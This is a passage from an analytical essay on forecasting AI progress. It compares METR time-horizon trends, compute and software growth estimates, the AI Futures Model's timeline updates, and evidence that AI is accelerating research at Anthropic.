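If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If a company also divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of total research compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen a seven-month doubling time for the horizon to 14 months.

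This rule changes the slower column of the worked projection a lot. Slowing from 4.5-fold to 1.55-fold growth is a fall of 71 per cent on a logarithmic scale. If software progress slows in the same proportion, its factor falls from 10 to about 2.0, or from 3 to about 1.4. The milestone is then 12 years away instead of 5 in the first case, and 18 instead of 9 in the second.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability the delay would be seven years. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

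Their forecast doesn't need a separate figure for post-training because it uses the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, which already reflects every improvement companies made between 2019 and 2025. They also calculated an implied rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year, but the forecast doesn't depend on it.

The rule's main weakness is that it assumes compute alone limits research, which rules out faster progress from AI systems doing the research. It also requires horizons and compute to have grown at constant rates. But horizon growth sped up after 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth, so the historical ratio may be too low for the RL era.

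### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives a more detailed forecast. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire programming staff. The forecasters guess how long a time horizon such an AI would need, then use the past trend to convert that horizon into the effective compute required. The model then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, accounting for limits on chips and staff and for AI speeding up research.

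The results depend heavily on how the horizon trend continues. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrived in 2029 if each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last, and in 2034 if growth was steadily exponential. Steady growth gave 2030 with the faster doubling time of about four months seen since RL began growing rapidly.

According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the setting for how quickly doublings become easier can move the projected date from 2028 to 2049. Uncertainty about the required horizon and the shape of the trend can therefore matter far more than the post-training estimate.

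The group has revised the model several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon needed for an Automated Coder, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, and his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to set the required effective compute, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The excess would then take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, to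 grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring because the uplift and revenue methods don't depend on a conversion between RL and pretraining compute. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and their overall medians still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

### Counting post-training twice

METR tests models after post-training, so a forecast fitted to their time horizons already includes past gains from RL. Adding a separate allowance for those gains would count them twice.

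Suppose the horizon has been doubling every four months, and a milestone requires a horizon about 1,000 times longer, or ten more doublings. If nothing changes, that takes 3.3 years. Now suppose two forecasters agree that compute has grown 4.5-fold a year, but one thinks software progress has been 3-fold a year and the other thinks 10-fold.

| | Software progress of 3 | Software progress of 10 |
|---|---|---|
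| Past growth in effective compute | 13.5-fold a year | 45-fold a year |
| Effective compute that ten doublings need | 3.8 orders of magnitude | 5.5 orders of magnitude |
| Time if everything grows as before | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Time if compute growth falls to 1.55-fold | 5.6 years | 4.6 years |

The forecaster with the higher estimate thinks effective compute has grown faster, but must also conclude that each doubling of the horizon required more effective compute. As long as trends continue, these two effects cancel and both forecasters predict the same date. If compute growth slows and software progress does not, their dates differ by a year.

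The first worked projection gave larger differences because it kept the requirement at six orders of magnitude regardless of the rate. That is reasonable if the requirement comes from independent evidence, such as a comparison with the human brain. If it comes from a benchmark trend, changing the rate should usually change the requirement too.

The first forecaster would double count post-training by keeping the requirement of 3.8 orders of magnitude but multiplying the loss-based rate of 3 by 3.3 to account for it. Effective compute would then seem to grow 45-fold a year, putting the milestone only 2.3 years away. That is a year too early, because RL had already helped to produce the four-month doubling. An extra allowance for post-training makes sense only if it will improve faster than it did during the period used to estimate the trend.

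### What ten times more effective compute buys

A forecast in orders of magnitude of effective compute is hard to interpret without knowing how much each one improves AI. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, roughly estimates this for AI that already matches top human experts. Each tenfold increase allows about 3 times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast, and raises their skill by 1.2 standard deviations, based on the spread of skill among people in a profession.

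In a profession of 2 million people, someone three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone four above ranks about 63rd. Six orders of magnitude would give roughly 700 times as many copies, nearly 4 times the speed and an extra 7.2 standard deviations. The last figure is well beyond the range of human ability, so the conversion is very speculative at that point.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, models improve by about 1.4 standard deviations a year on this scale with 3-fold annual software progress, and by about 2 with 10-fold. Greenblatt's figure for total growth in effective compute was about 15-fold a year, close to the 13.5-fold (4.5 × 3) of the slower case.

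Greenblatt's conversion is based partly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were about one standard deviation apart on human exams and, Greenblatt guessed, 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude apart in effective compute. The rest of the evidence comes from OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3, each about one standard deviation better than the last at competition programming and mathematics. Because o3 had ten times o1's RL compute, not ten times its total training compute, the conversion treats tenfold more RL compute as roughly tenfold more effective compute. This may hold for contest problems but is unlikely to hold for all kinds of work.

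### A one-time boost or a lasting trend?

Forecasters disagree most about whether the faster progress since 2024 will last. Those who consider it a one-time boost argue that tenfold increases in RL compute were cheap only while RL was a small part of training. Ord's low estimate of the returns to RL supports this view, and Nesov noted in 2025 that pretraining might also limit what RL can add.

Kokotajlo found this explanation very plausible in December 2025. The speed-up had appeared on many benchmarks about when companies began to scale up RL, so he expected growth to start falling back towards its long-run average around the end of 2025.

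*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, similarly predicted that progress would slow in 2026 and return fully to the old seven-month doubling time in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months make time horizons about 116 times longer, compared with 11 times at the old rate. Models would then stay about two years ahead of the old trend.

However, companies can improve RL algorithms and build more varied tasks, and better pretraining may make RL more productive, as it did in the chess experiments. Some forecasters also expect growth in time horizons to accelerate, because an AI that learns to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks might need to learn little more to work for several months. A commenter on one such argument replied that junior programmers who can finish weeks-long tasks don't automatically become good at running years-long projects.

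Projections depend heavily on the doubling time. In METR's November 2026 tests, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 6.2 more doublings. That is just under two years at 3.6 months per doubling, and more than three and a half years at seven months.

### The 2025 predictions against METR's November 2026 report

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Earlier estimates put this in context.

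| Period or report | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's November 2026 report | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The first three figures come from Greenblatt in August 2025. The expected return to slower growth had not appeared by November 2026, so Kokotajlo's guess that it would begin around the end of 2025 looks wrong so far. The prediction of a full return by 2027 can still come true. Trend lines are also slow to show changes in the latest models because they average over many models.

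The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test for the bias that would arise if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

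Progress stayed fast, but the trend can't show that post-training was the reason. Several leading models of 2026 probably had much larger pretraining runs, and models can also gain from longer reasoning and better scaffolding. METR also changed its test, because its previous tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Most of METR's tasks are software problems with checkable answers, where RL works best.

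The boost from RL may also have faded, with AI systems that speed up research taking its place. In spring 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos, Todd considered this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Greenblatt had estimated that AI made researchers' labour about 1.6 times more productive. Todd thought this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times faster, because research also needs compute. He considered a lucky result or an unusually large training run more likely explanations for Mythos.

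The evidence for faster research was stronger by the autumn. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period included the rise of reasoning models, so the speed-up is in addition to the boost from RL.

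METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), it had no decisive evidence. Public time horizons don't show a doubling in pace, which would have cut their doubling time from about four months to two. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which could explain the difference.

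Anthropic gave METR separate figures for pretraining, RL and the compute used for each, which could help estimate how much each stage contributes to capability. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't make that estimate.

### What the estimate implies for self-accelerating research

AI 2027 used the term "progress multiplier" for the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Its developers now call this AI R&D uplift. It does not measure what post-training adds to a model. If software progress is normally 10-fold a year, a progress multiplier of 2 produces two years of progress in one year, or 100-fold. A new technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 raises that year's progress to 20-fold, and progress returns to 10-fold the next year.

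In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's assessment that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They now expect an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They based this change in their forecast mainly on how quickly research was accelerating, so a better estimate of post-training's past contribution would probably do little to reverse it.

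Naam disputes projections of rapid automation, using internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the time horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times longer than those both companies' models achieved on real internal work. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its models could be further ahead.

The rate of software progress still matters for what happens after full automation. Greenblatt's median guess is that AI could then produce six orders of magnitude of software progress in the first year. That equals about 12.6 years of progress at a normal rate of 3-fold a year, or 6 years at 10-fold. A forecaster who believes the higher rate therefore has to assume about half the speed-up to reach the same result.

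But the higher rate may include gains that AI researchers can't easily accelerate. If much of the past progress came from cheap increases in RL compute, or from data and training tasks that people spent months building, then a company with a fixed number of chips can't get the same gains just by having its researchers think faster. It would have to find more efficient algorithms or have AI build the training tasks. New ideas also become harder to find. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, better research judgement alone was enough to keep progress accelerating in 38 per cent of simulations, but not in the median case.
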